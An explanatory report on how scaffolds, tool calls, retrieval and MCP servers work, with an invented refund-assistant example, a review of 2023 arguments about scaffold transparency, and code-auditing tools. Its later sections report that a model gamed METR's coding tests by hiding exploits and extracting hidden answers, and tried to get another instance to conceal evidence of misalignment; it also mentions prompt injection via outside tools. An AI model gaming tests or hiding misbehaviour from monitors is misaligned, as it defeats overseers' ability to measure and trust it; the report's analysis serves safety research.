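# Tool use and retrieval in deployed language models: what can be inspected and what stays opaque

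## How does a language model call tools and use retrieved documents?

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and predicts what should come next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. By itself, the network can only produce text. It cannot look up an order, send an email, open a file or consult documents that were not in its training data. Companies that deploy language models therefore put ordinary software around them. This software, the scaffold (many developers say "harness"), assembles the model's input, passes it in, processes the output and acts on it.

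Much of what a scaffold does is tool calling or retrieval. In tool calling, the model writes structured text that names a tool and its arguments, and the scaffold then runs the tool. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches passages from a document store and adds them to the model's input before the model answers. The model's context is everything it can read at one step, including instructions, tool descriptions, the conversation so far, retrieved passages and earlier tool results.

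In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) joined a text generator to a searchable index of Wikipedia and gave RAG its name. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) prompted a model to alternate between written reasoning and actions such as a Wikipedia search, and added each result to the context. A few months later, in *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a model to decide which tools to call, when, and with what arguments, starting from a handful of demonstrations per tool. OpenAI made tool calling a commercial feature, under the name "function calling", on 13 June 2023 (*Function calling and other API updates*). In 2024, Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI applications to outside systems (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*).

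### A refund assistant

In an invented example, an online shop runs an assistant that answers customers' messages, and its model has four tools. `search_policy` searches the shop's policy documents, `get_order` looks up an order, `issue_refund` pays money back, and `send_email` writes to the customer. The shop's developers built the first three tools, while `send_email` runs on an outside mail company's servers.

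The shop's policy documents allow returns within 30 days of delivery, and any single refund above $200 needs a human employee's approval. The $200 limit is a permission rule, and a few lines of code in the scaffold enforce it by holding any larger refund. The 30-day limit is a sentence in a document. No code in the scaffold compares dates, so this limit has an effect only if the model has the sentence in its context, or learned something similar in training, and applies it.

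### One tool call, step by step

For each tool, the developers write a description in a fixed format called a schema. Here is one for `issue_refund`, in roughly the form that OpenAI's interface takes:

```json
{
  "type": "function",
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Refund one order. Check the return policy first.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id":   { "type": "string" },
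      "amount_usd": { "type": "number" }
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount_usd"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  },
  "strict": true
}
```

And here, slightly simplified, is a call that matches it:

```json
{
  "call_id": "call_03",
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "arguments": { "order_id": "A-1042", "amount_usd": 89.00 }
}
```

The schema reaches the model as text. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, the provider inserts tool definitions into the system message, the block of instructions at the start of the context, in a syntax the model was trained on. The definitions take up context space like any other text. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model receives the schema and the function's results, but never the code that implements the function. The words "Check the return policy first" are therefore a request in prose, which no code in this scaffold enforces.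 If a description is wrong about what its function does, the model can detect the error only from the results.

Suppose a customer writes that she would like to return the headphones from order A-1042. The run then goes like this.

1. The scaffold assembles the context (the shop's instructions, the four tool descriptions, the customer's message) and sends it to the model.
2. The model generates text. In place of a reply to the customer, it writes a structured block that names `get_order` and gives A-1042 as the argument.
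3. The scaffold parses the block, checks the arguments against the schema, and applies any permission rule for that tool.
4. The scaffold runs the matching function, which in this case queries the order database.
5. The scaffold adds the result to the conversation, tagged with the identifier of the call, and sends the longer context to the model.
6. The model writes either another tool call, in which case the scaffold goes back to step 3, or a final reply.

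Anthropic describes this as a "while" loop, in which the application runs the requested tool and continues as long as the model's response ends in a tool request. The loop also stops if the model hits a length limit or refuses. In the headphones case, the loop might run four times. `get_order` returns a price of $89 and a delivery date twelve days ago. `search_policy` returns a passage about the 30-day window. The model then writes the `issue_refund` call shown above, the scaffold finds that 89 is below 200, and the payment goes out. Finally, the model calls `send_email` and then writes a closing message in the chat.

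The model only writes text, and the scaffold does everything that has an effect on the world. If the scaffold discarded the `issue_refund` block, the shop would pay nothing. The shop would also pay nothing if the model told the customer "I have refunded your order" without writing the call.

The checks in step 3 are easy to overrate. Depending on the interface, a model may by default try to follow a schema but not always succeed. OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes calls follow the schema reliably, and recommends leaving it on. With strict mode, `order_id` will be a string and `amount_usd` will be a number, but a schema of this kind can't establish whether A-1042 is the order the customer meant or whether 89 is the right amount.

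Developers can take some of these choices away from the model. OpenAI advises them not to have the model fill in arguments that the application already knows. In its refund example, earlier steps have already determined the order number, so the tool should take no parameters and the code should supply the number. A separate setting controls the choice of tool. The model normally decides whether to call a tool, but the developer can require a call, force a particular tool, limit the model to a subset of tools, or forbid calls entirely. The shop in our example uses none of these controls, so its model picks the tool and writes both arguments.

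### How retrieval finds a passage

The `search_policy` tool has its own hidden pipeline, which begins before any customer writes in, when software splits the documents into passages. Lewis and colleagues split each article in a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into separate 100-word chunks, 21 million in total. The split is mechanical, so a rule can end up in one chunk and its exception in the next.

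An embedding model, a neural network separate from the one that answers customers, then turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers. Training arranges these lists so that texts on similar matters tend to get similar vectors. In the arrangement that *Beyond Words* (2024) describes, a database stores the passage vectors, the same embedding model turns the user's question into a vector in the same space, and a similarity search returns the *k* closest passages. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For a query vector *q* and a passage vector *d*,

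$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}=\frac{\sum_i q_i d_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2}}$$

The value is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough for an example. Say the model searches for "return window headphones", and the embedding model turns this into *q* = (2, 1, 2), a vector of length 3. The shop's store holds three passages:

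| Passage | Vector *d* | *q · d* | Length of *d* | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers may return items within 30 days of delivery | (2, 2, 1) | 8 | 3 | 8/9 ≈ 0.89 |
| Damaged goods: replacement and repair | (0, 4, 3) | 10 | 5 | 10/15 ≈ 0.67 |
| Gift cards do not expire | (−1, 2, 2) | 4 | 3 | 4/9 ≈ 0.44 |

With *k* = 2, the tool returns the passages on the 30-day window and on damaged goods, but not the one on gift cards. The scaffold then places the two returned passages in the context.

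Small settings in this pipeline can change what the model reads. Lewis and colleagues ranked passages by the plain inner product *q · d*, without dividing by the lengths as the cosine does. On the numbers above, that puts the damaged-goods passage first, with 10 against 8. The same two passages still come back at *k* = 2, but at *k* = 1 the model would get only the damaged-goods passage and miss the 30-day rule. The two measures give the same order if all passage vectors have the same length, and many systems scale them that way. Comparing a query with every passage in a large store is slow, so Lewis and colleagues used an approximate index, which can miss a passage that an exact search would find.

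The last step is insertion, and here deployed systems have moved away from the 2020 design. The original system ran its generator on each retrieved passage separately and then combined the results. In one version, the probability of an answer *y* to an input *x* was

$$p(y\mid x)\approx\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{top-}k} p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,z)$$

where *z* runs over the retrieved passages and *p*(*z* | *x*) is the weight that the retriever gives to each. An observer could read off how much each passage contributed to an output. Lewis and colleagues did so for a generated text about Hemingway, and found one passage dominating as the model began the title *The Sun Also Rises*, after which the weights flattened out. A scaffold that pastes all the passages into one context gets no such number. Whatever weighing takes place happens inside the model.

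A passage given to a model also may not be the source of its answer. On a set of real search questions, the 2020 system answered correctly in 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved passage contained the correct answer. Some of those answers may have drawn on indirect clues in the passages, and others presumably came from information stored in the weights during training. The refund assistant might well also tell a customer "30 days" without having searched, because thirty-day return windows are common in retail.

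### Who decides to search

In the system of Lewis and colleagues, code retrieved passages for every query, and the generator did not decide whether to retrieve. Yao and colleagues made search an action that the model could take. Their model had three commands for Wikipedia: search for an entity, look up a string on the page, and finish with an answer. It wrote its own search terms and, after reading the results, could search again with different terms.

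Letting the model write the query is more flexible, but it introduces other kinds of failure. Yao and colleagues hand-labelled a sample of failures on multi-step questions. In 23% of them, the search had returned nothing or nothing useful. Another 47% were reasoning errors, including runs where the model kept repeating the same steps. The model was Google's PaLM-540B, which is several generations old, so the percentages should not be applied to current systems. The same kinds of failure are still possible in any design where the model writes the query.

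An auditor needs different evidence for the two designs. If code retrieves policy passages for every message, the auditor can confirm from the code alone that a search precedes every answer. If search is a tool, as in the refund assistant, the auditor can tell from the code only that a search could happen, and needs a record of the particular run to check whether it did. The shop could guarantee a search at the start of each conversation by forcing a call to `search_policy`, but the model would still write the search terms.

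Some providers also run the search themselves. Anthropic runs web search, web page fetching and code execution on its own servers. One request from an application can lead to several rounds of searching before the application gets a response. The model chooses after each round whether to search again, up to a maximum number of rounds. The application takes no part in these rounds, but it receives blocks that show what ran and what came back.

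### Tools that someone else hosts

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives AI applications and outside services one common format for connecting. Previously, developers had to write separate code for each pairing of an application with a service. The MCP documentation (2026) calls the AI application the host and a program that offers tools or data a server. The host creates a component called a client for each server, to maintain the connection to it. A server can run on the same machine as the host, as a file-access server usually does, or remotely on another company's systems.

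The client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns the name, description and argument schema of each tool it offers. The host merges the lists from all its servers into a single registry for the model. When the model writes a call, the host intercepts it, sends it to the right server as a `tools/call` request, and puts the result into the conversation. This is the same loop as before, except that step 4 now happens in a program that somebody else may control. The protocol covers only this exchange, not how the application uses the model or manages its context.

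In the refund assistant, the shop's code can call the mail company's server, but it does not contain the function behind `send_email`. The mail company also writes the tool's description that goes into the model's context, and can change it. *Tools* (2026), the part of the Model Context Protocol specification that governs tools, allows the list of tools to vary over time and with the caller's credentials. A host can subscribe to notices of changes, but their delivery is not guaranteed, so the Model Context Protocol documentation advises hosts to request the list again at intervals as well. Reading the shop's repository therefore does not show which tool descriptions the model received on a given date.

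Servers can label their tools, for instance as read-only or destructive. A post by the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) describes these labels as hints, and an untrustworthy server can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files. Applications must treat the labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Anything an outside server returns can also contain prompt injection, which is text that the model mistakes for an instruction. The specification describes tools as "model-controlled" and recommends, but does not require, that a human be able to refuse a call.

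Versions of the protocol before July 2026 had sessions, which let a server recognize a client from one request to the next. In the July 2026 version each request is independent, so a server that needs to keep track of, say, a shopping basket returns an identifier, and the model has to write that identifier into its later calls. The announcement of the Model Context Protocol (2026) release argues that this works better than session state hidden in the transport layer, because the model can see the identifier and use it across tools. It should also help auditors, since the identifier appears in the text of the calls. However, continuity between calls now depends on the model choosing the right identifier and copying it correctly, which is why the specification advises servers to check the caller's authorization on every call.

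The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standard has spread widely. The project reports that its main software kits are downloaded nearly half a billion times a month. This figure is self-reported, and automated builds inflate such counts, so it is weak evidence of how many deployed systems use MCP.

### What code fixes and what the model decides

The assistant's work divides up as follows.

| Step | What settles it |
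|---|---|
| Which tools exist and how their schemas describe them | Code, plus the mail company's server for `send_email` |
| Whether to search the policy, and in what words | The model |
| Which passages come back for a given search | Code and the embedding model |
| Which tool to call next, with what arguments | The model |
| Whether the arguments have the right form | Code |
| Whether the order falls within the 30-day window | The model |
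| Whether a refund above $200 goes ahead | Code, which holds it, and then a human employee |
| What the email tells the customer | The model |
| When the run ends | The model, or a limit in the code |

The third row is less clear-cut than the others. Given the same store, the same query and an exact search, the pipeline will normally return the same passages, so an auditor can rerun it and check. It is harder to explain why the embedding model puts two texts close together, because that model is itself a neural network.

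The row on the 30-day window is the one the shop should probably worry about. `get_order` returns a delivery date, so the shop could have enforced the window with one line of code inside `issue_refund`. Instead, its best-known rule depends on the model reading a passage and subtracting the dates.

### Code, logs and weights

An auditor can look in three places to learn how this assistant behaves. The first is the code, which includes the scaffold, the tool functions, the schemas, the permission rules and the retrieval settings. Anyone with access can determine what the assistant is able to do by reading the code, without running the system. If the check in `issue_refund` is correct and no other route leads to the payment system, the assistant cannot pay out $250 without an employee's approval, whatever the model writes. The mail company's server and any tools that the model provider hosts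 also run on code, but the shop's auditor usually can't see it.

Logs record the inputs, calls, results, approvals and times of a given run. For order A-1042, they can show whether `search_policy` ran before the refund, which passages it returned, and what arguments the model wrote. This record is harder to assemble when tools run on other companies' machines. The 2026 release of the Model Context Protocol standardizes the names of the trace identifiers sent with each request. One trace can then follow a call from the host through the server to whatever the server calls, provided that each party records it.

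The model's choices come from its weights. In the logs, it went straight to `issue_refund` for one customer and searched the policy first for another, and the code permits both. The difference arose in the computation that the weights performed on two slightly different contexts, and in the activations, which are the intermediate numbers of that computation. A shop that rents its model through an API can't access the weights or the activations. The company that trained the model has both, but they are billions of numbers, and nobody wrote a rule into them for when to check a return policy.

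## Why was scaffolding expected to make AI systems easier to understand?

An auditor can read the refund assistant's code but has no comparable way to read its weights. Because of this difference, several researchers argued in 2023 that an AI system would be easier to understand and correct if more of its ability came from the scaffold and less from the network inside it. They were writing about language model agents, programs that repeatedly call a language model, act on what it writes and feed the results back to it. Early examples were AutoGPT, which pursued a user's goal by prompting a model for one step after another, and Voyager, which played Minecraft by writing code.

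### The argument in 2023

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described agents as made of language model parts that solve "human-comprehensible tasks, composed along human-comprehensible interfaces". He compared training a larger model end to end, which means adjusting the whole system for the final result, with putting more structure around smaller models. He thought that of two equally capable systems, the one that relied more on structure was safer.

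Christiano argued that people can more easily see what a decomposed system is doing and have more points at which to step in. The models inside can also be weaker, and he thought weaker models were less likely to behave well in training while concealing other aims. He also thought agents could become as useful as humans "before we start seeing any serious form of reward hacking", in which a system learns to score well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to track. A program like AutoGPT takes steps that a person would rate highly given the goal, so nobody has to turn the goal into a measurable target.

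In *On the future of language models* (2023), Owen Cotton-Barratt distinguished goal-directedness that developers write into an agent's scaffold from goal-directedness that finetuning selects for. Finetuning is further training that adjusts a model's weights to improve its performance on some task. If a scaffold gives the model an explicit goal, asks for a plan and passes each step to another call, then the goal and the plan exist as English sentences, so developers can read the agent's thoughts and rewrite its goals. He called this "transparency-by-construction". He granted that nobody can read the process that produces each sentence, but he thought that process might be much less agent-like than the whole system.

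The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini made a similar argument in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023). The agents they describe keep their beliefs, desires and plans in a file, in ordinary language, and the code around the model fixes what role each entry plays. Observers can then explain an agent's behaviour as they explain a person's, by citing reasons. The network that writes the plans remains uninterpretable, but so do a human planner's neurons. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini started from an earlier estimate of about a 10% chance that humans lose control of advanced AI with catastrophic results, and illustrated how language agents might lower it to 1.9% or even 0.05%. Both lower figures come from multiplying assumed reductions, and they depend on developers choosing this architecture.

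### What the argument takes for granted

Suppose the shop had built its refund assistant in the 2023 style, with code calling the model at fixed points. One call extracts the order number from the customer's message, and code fetches the order. Another call reads the policy passage and returns the length of the return window in days. A third call takes the window and two dates and returns yes or no. Code then issues or declines the refund, and a last call drafts the email.

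This assistant would be easy to audit. The shop could run the yes-or-no call on five hundred pairs of dates and count the errors. If a customer got a wrong refund, someone could read the intermediate answers and find the one that was wrong. But the argument that such a system is transparent as a whole has three premises:

- **Each part does a task that a person understands.** Otherwise nobody can say what a correct answer from that part would be.
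- **The parts communicate only through readable text.** If one call could pass another a message that people misread, the intermediate answers would be an incomplete account of the run.
- **No part is capable enough to plan on its own.** If the call that drafts the email could pursue an aim across many steps, its readable output might serve that aim and not report it.

*On the future of language models* gives a mechanical argument for the premise about planning. A language model produces one token, roughly a word or part of a word, per forward pass, which is a single run of the input through the network. A pass is roughly a multiplication of some large matrices. It can look up a lot of stored knowledge but do little new thinking, so even a very strong model should fail to give the remainder of a 352-digit number divided by a 219-digit one in a single pass. Longer thinking has to be done through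 the text the model writes. One commenter on the post gave a probability of more than 90% that it is possible to build safe agents that automate nearly all human-level alignment research, while their models remain unable to do substantial goal-directed reasoning within one pass.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini added that the model inside an agent would lack information about its situation. Its prompt might ask how someone with certain beliefs and desires would act, without revealing that the answer will direct an agent's actions. Its weights do not change while the agent runs. It could therefore pursue a plan of its own only by storing the plan in the agent's memory file, where people could read it.

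### The replies

The commenter habryka objected to Christiano's description of agents. He wrote that splitting tasks into comprehensible pieces did not improve performance on almost any task at the time, and that AutoGPT did not work. He expected developers to get better agents by training models end to end in complicated, game-like environments, where the models would learn to do long-term planning internally. He said such agents would be among the hardest to audit. Another commenter offered Voyager as a counterexample, because removing parts of its scaffold one at a time had shown that they mattered. habryka accepted the example, but suspected that a company with full access to the model would train it more and use less scaffolding.

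In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano responded by predicting a widening gap between a model's immediate answers and what it could do with written reasoning, tools and decomposition. He gave a 50% chance that splitting a task among model calls that each see only part of the context would help about as much as written reasoning does. He guessed that end-to-end optimization would make "at most marginal differences" to how well agents worked. He thought that where developers did use it, models would still reason in steps that look comprehensible and use the same tools as people. He had also qualified his original claim by saying that progress on agents built from readable parts had at best marginal relevance to systems optimized end to end.

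Under the post by Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, a commenter pointed out that developers already trained models on human ratings of fairly long tasks (reinforcement learning from human feedback). The commenter argued that this training in effect gives a model the information that it will serve as the core of an agent, and that developers would soon train variants specifically for this role. Kirk-Giannini replied that such a system was not what he and Goldstein meant by a language agent, and that the existence of less safe designs did not count against a safer one. This reply defends the claim that the design is safer, but their probability estimates still depend on companies adopting it. The commenter doubted that companies would do so if something else worked better or made more money.

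Cotton-Barratt anticipated much of this in *On the future of language models*. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" is that methods which build in human knowledge tend to lose, over time, to general methods that use more computation. Applied to agents, it suggests that optimization will eventually make the scaffold incomprehensible, or replace the English its parts use to communicate with something more efficient. The post replies that transparent designs can also use more computation, and that researchers could require transparency as they search for better designs. It mainly recommends against training agents to be effective at large tasks in the world. The post warns that a system whose agency comes from such selection may have reasons to misrepresent its thoughts, so the thoughts we can read deserve less trust.

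### From pipelines to one loop

Developers have since done what Cotton-Barratt advised against. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the results, and training makes the choices that led to higher scores more likely. OpenAI used this method to teach o3, released in April 2025, when and how to use tools. Many developers now train models on whole tasks in which the model calls tools, reads the results and continues until it has finished. This is close to habryka's forecast, and Christiano's guess about marginal differences now looks wrong.

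Scaffolds have also changed. In many products, one general loop in which the model picks every step has replaced the fixed pipeline, as in the shop's actual assistant. This weakens the premise that the system is made of comprehensible parts. The shop could test the date comparison alone in the pipeline, where one call did nothing else, but it can't in the loop, where the model's task is to handle the customer. The model may compare the dates in its written reasoning before a tool call, or only in its activations.

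Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex give the model a shell, a tool that runs whatever command the model writes. A shell can replace dozens of narrow tools. If the shop switched to one, a tool that takes a single string would replace `issue_refund` and its two named arguments. That string could be a forty-line script that looks up orders, compares dates and pays customers. A person can read the script afterwards, but before the run, the tool's schema gives almost no information about what a call might do. This also limits what an auditor can learn from the scaffold code.

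The prediction that AI systems would communicate in readable text has held up better. Current models still write their reasoning in something close to English, use command lines and search engines designed for people, and pass text to other instances of themselves. Christiano's forecast was more accurate than habryka's on this point. Readable text does not necessarily reveal the computation behind it, and this report covers the evidence on stated reasoning later.

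Decomposition has also returned in a different form. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports OpenAI's results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8 alone and 91.9 in a mode that splits the task among subagents, which are further instances of a model. The 3.1-point gain removes a little over a quarter of the remaining failures. This gives Christiano's 50% bet some support, though it is one benchmark, reported by the developer, with no comparison against the gain from written reasoning. It gives less support to his safety argument, because in most such systems the model decides how to split the work and writes the subagents' instructions. People can read the resulting structure after the run, but nobody designed it beforehand.

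The premise about planning has held up worst. The argument from the forward pass may still hold, but a single call to the model can now contain many thousands of tokens of reasoning, which is ample room to plan. Models also have information about their situation, because the tool definitions in the context show that their output can lead to actions. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the environment in which it was being evaluated. OpenAI also told METR of incidents in which the model tried to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment, using readable text meant to mislead the people who might read it.

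### GPT-5.6 Sol and the reward hacking forecast

METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR ran GPT-5.6 Sol in a simple ReAct scaffold and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with that scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task rules out. In some runs, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

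The measured time horizon depends on what the scorers do with such runs.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not regard any of these as a robust measurement. It thought the model was not far beyond its competitors, based on other benchmark results and the general trend. It also believes that the scaffold's prompts and the tasks' wording can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report, although METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

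Given this, Christiano's forecast looks wrong, though the meanings of "serious" and "human-level usefulness" are open to some dispute. By METR's lower figure, Sol completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person more than a working day, and it games its tests often enough to make the measurement unreliable. METR does not trace the gaming to a cause in training, but one would expect it from a model rewarded for passing automated checks. The finding does not refute his conditional claim, because Sol is a large, heavily trained model in a thin scaffold, which is the kind of system he considered less safe. It does count against the expectation that useful agents would come from systems with less training and more scaffolding.

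The report also gives some support to the case for readable systems. METR had access to Sol's raw chain of thought and found the model's misbehaviour fairly overt. It credits OpenAI with closely monitoring its internal use of the model and with not training against the chain of thought, because such training would push the model to hide its intentions. METR was reassured that these faults were detected, since this suggested that worse ones would be too. It would worry more if a later model showed far fewer faults, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

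### Explicit structure after 2025

Scaffolds still have advocates, but for different reasons. In *Language Models will be Scaffolds*, Alex Zhang (2026) argues that today's networks are far more capable than their ordinary use reveals, and that people will soon use "language model" to mean what they now call a scaffold. His own proposal, the recursive language model, is a scaffold in which a model works inside an interactive programming session and can call itself on parts of a problem. Zhang bases his case on capability and never claims that such systems are easier to understand. A recursive model does leave a trail of code and sub-questions. But Zhang wants to train these systems, and training a model to decompose problems well again selects for results, and now selects the decomposition too.

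*It's LIT! Reliability-Optimized LLMs with Inspectable Tools* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) makes transparency an explicit goal. A model can often solve a problem with any of several tools, some much easier to check than others. LIT gives each tool a penalty, which is higher if the tool performs unreliably across inputs, is hard to debug or takes complicated arguments.

| Tool | Cost |
|---|---|
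| Calculator | 2 |
| Database loader | 3 |
| Python or Pandas code | Rises with the number of lines and imported packages |
| Forecast by linear regression | 6 |
| Forecast by ARIMA, a statistical time-series model | 8 |
| Text classification by logistic regression | 7 |
| Text classification by BERT, a neural network | 20 |
| Asking the language model itself | 30 |

The cost of a solution is the sum over the tools it uses,

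$$C(s)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} c(t_i)$$

where *t*₁ to *t*ₙ are the calls in the candidate sequence *s*. A prompt gives the model these costs and five worked examples. It then asks for two to four sequences of calls that would answer the question, the total cost of each, and the execution of the cheapest, with the proviso that accuracy must not suffer.

In one example, the model had to predict the share of patent applications that the US patent office would accept in the first four months of 2013. One candidate solution loaded the database (3) and ran a short script on past acceptance rates (3), totaling 6. The other loaded the database (3), ran a shorter script (2.24) and passed the results to a linear regression (6), totaling 11.24. The model chose the first, whereas without LIT it had used an ARIMA forecast. Both the script and the forecast predicted badly, but a reader can see why the script did,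 because its code uses only the first four months of the historical data.

Zhang and colleagues tested five models on 13 types of question about patents and conference papers. LIT's average cost score was similar or better in 61 of the 65 combinations, and its performance was similar or better in 48. The results are weaker when averaged by difficulty. Easy questions already had low-cost solutions, and on hard ones most of the models kept using high-cost tools. Both inspectable and opaque tools can handle the medium questions, so the choice of tool matters most there. LIT lowered the average cost on medium questions for all five models (from 25.1 to 13.5 for GPT-4), but average performance also fell for all five, by 0.01 to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, so some of the gain in inspectability apparently reduced accuracy. All five models date from 2023 and 2024, and the experiments do not show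 whether a model trained heavily by reinforcement learning would follow such a prompt or find ways around it.

LIT makes the chosen sequence easier to check, but the model's weights still determine which sequences it proposes. No code lists the possible solutions, so the model may omit the lowest-cost adequate one, and reading the prompt won't show why. The model also adds up the costs and judges whether the lower-cost option would be accurate enough. In the refund assistant, a function that compares two dates might have a cost of 2, and the model's own judgement of the return window a cost of 30. LIT would favour the function, but only if the model proposed a sequence that includes it.

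The shop could move part of this work into code. Its scaffold could compute each candidate's total and run the candidate with the lowest, and an auditor could then check the choice by repeating the sums. The scaffold could also reject any candidate that issues a refund without first calling the date function. The shop would then no longer depend on the model to propose the right sequence, but its developers would again be writing a step of the pipeline by hand.

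## What can an auditor learn from the scaffold code?

Before any customer uses the refund assistant, an auditor with access to its repository can learn a lot through static analysis, which means examining code and configuration without running the system. A person can do some of this by reading, and programs can do some of the rest.

### What is settled before a run

| Question | Where to look | The refund assistant |
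|---|---|---|
| Which tools exist? | Tool definitions and MCP configuration | Three of the shop's own functions and one outside mail server |
| With which credentials do they run? | Key storage and environment settings | A payment key, a database account and a mail account |
| What can each tool reach? | Function bodies, account rights, network rules | `get_order` can read any customer's order, not just those of the customer in the chat |
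| What enters the context? | The code that assembles the input | Instructions, tool descriptions, the conversation, retrieved passages, tool results |
| Who can write to the document store? | The store's access settings | Anyone who can edit the shop's shared policy folder |
| What does the scaffold log? | The logging code | Inputs, calls, results, approvals and times |
| Can a run go on forever? | The loop | No, if the code sets a maximum number of calls |

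An auditor needs the deployment's configuration as well as its code, because the code may not show everything a tool's credentials permit. For example, the body of `issue_refund` may contain only a refund request, while the payment key it uses also permits transfers. Only the payment provider's settings would show that the key has this permission.

The last row is less trivial than it looks. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes an analysis that searches agent code for loops in which the model can repeat costly or state-changing actions with no effective limit. It notes that earlier tools did not check for such loops.

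### Following data to a payment

Taint tracking is a standard technique for finding security flaws. The analyst names the sources, where untrusted data enters a program, and the sinks, the operations where bad data can do damage. An analysis tool then follows the data through assignments and function calls and reports any route from a source to a sink that lacks an adequate check. In a web application, the source might be a form field and the sink a database query.

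Suppose the shop's refund function looks like this:

```python
@tool
def issue_refund(order_id: str, amount_usd: float):
    if amount_usd > 200:
        return hold_for_employee(order_id, amount_usd)
    return payments.refund(order_id, amount_usd)
```

The `@tool` line makes the function available to the model. The sink is `payments.refund`, and it receives data from two arguments that the model wrote after reading the customer's message, the order record and the policy passages.

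Data is hard to trace through the model. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), an audit of software that runs agents on a user's own machine, argues that agents need their own kind of taint analysis, which follows data from the prompt through the model to the tool. But the weights contain no line of code that copies a customer's message into `amount_usd`. The cautious solution is to assume that anything in the context may influence anything the model writes, but this doesn't distinguish a sentence that determined the amount from one that made no difference.

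The analysis still shows the shop that the only check between the model and the payment is the comparison with 200. The code doesn't compare the amount with the price of the order or check that the order belongs to the customer in the chat. `issue_refund` can also run without a prior `get_order` call, because it uses no value that only `get_order` could supply.

The loop lets the model call the four tools in any order. There are 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 340 possible sequences of one to four calls, and in 155 of them (46%) a refund comes before any order lookup. The share in real runs may differ, because the model may look up the order first nearly every time, or it may skip the lookup whenever a customer states the price. The code is the same in both cases, so the auditor would need logs or experiments to find the frequency.

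The shop could also change `issue_refund` to look up the order itself and take the price from the record. Then no refund could go out without a lookup, and the model would no longer supply the amount.

### Agent Audit

*Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) presents an open-source scanner that applies this kind of analysis to agents written in Python. Four components examine a project in parallel. They follow data through the Python code, search for exposed passwords and keys, read MCP configuration files, and look for excessive system privileges. The configuration checks look for problems such as a server with access to too much of the file system or one from an unverified publisher.

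The scanner gives each finding a confidence score. A risky flow inside a function marked as a tool starts at 0.90, compared with 0.55 for ordinary functions, because a model may have written the tool's input. If the scanner recognizes a check along the route, it multiplies the score by 0.20. Scores of 0.92 or more call for immediate action, those from 0.60 produce a warning, and the scanner hides anything below 0.30. Before other adjustments, an unchecked flow in a tool therefore produces a warning, but a recognized check lowers its score to 0.18, so the scanner hides it.

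One of the recognized checks tests a value's type. For `issue_refund`, this would confirm that the amount is a number, but not that the amount is correct. The sinks the paper names are operations that are dangerous in any program, such as running code, system commands and database queries. They do not include calls to a payment service, so the scanner would presumably miss the most consequential line in the shop's code unless somebody wrote a rule for it.

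On a benchmark of 42 known flaws in 22 code samples, Agent Audit found 40 and raised 6 false alarms. Two general-purpose scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, found 10 and 11 with no false alarms. Zhang, Nian and Zhao built the benchmark themselves. The gap partly reflects what each tool was built to examine, since 10 of the 42 flaws involve MCP configuration, which the other scanners do not interpret. Agent Audit follows data only within a single function. If `issue_refund` passed the amount to a helper function that made the payment, Agent Audit would stop tracking the amount at that call.

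*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which shares all three of these authors, reports a larger exercise with the same tool. It scanned six open-source agent projects (OpenHands, Generative Agents, SWE-agent, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct) and produced 617 findings.

| Result of the scan | Share of the 617 findings |
|---|---|
| Critical severity | 269 (44%) |
| Highest confidence tier | 134 (22%) |
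| Tool misuse, meaning tool functions that accept unvalidated input from the model | 64% |

The 617 security findings are patterns that the scan counted in code. Nobody showed that an attacker could exploit all of them or that any had harmed a user. Some of the projects exist to run code that a model writes, so a flow from the model to a command may be intended.

Nian and colleagues' appendix gives some reason for caution about their claim that the scan is a conservative lower bound on the problem. A later version of the tool produced 680 raw findings on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and automatically classed 615 of them as likely false positives. Most of those concerned powers that OpenClaw deliberately gives its extensions. Of the remaining 65, the triage confirmed 31 and left 34 for manual review. The false-positive rate on the six projects may have been much lower, but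 a scanner of this kind cannot determine which powers a developer meant to grant.

### AgentLens

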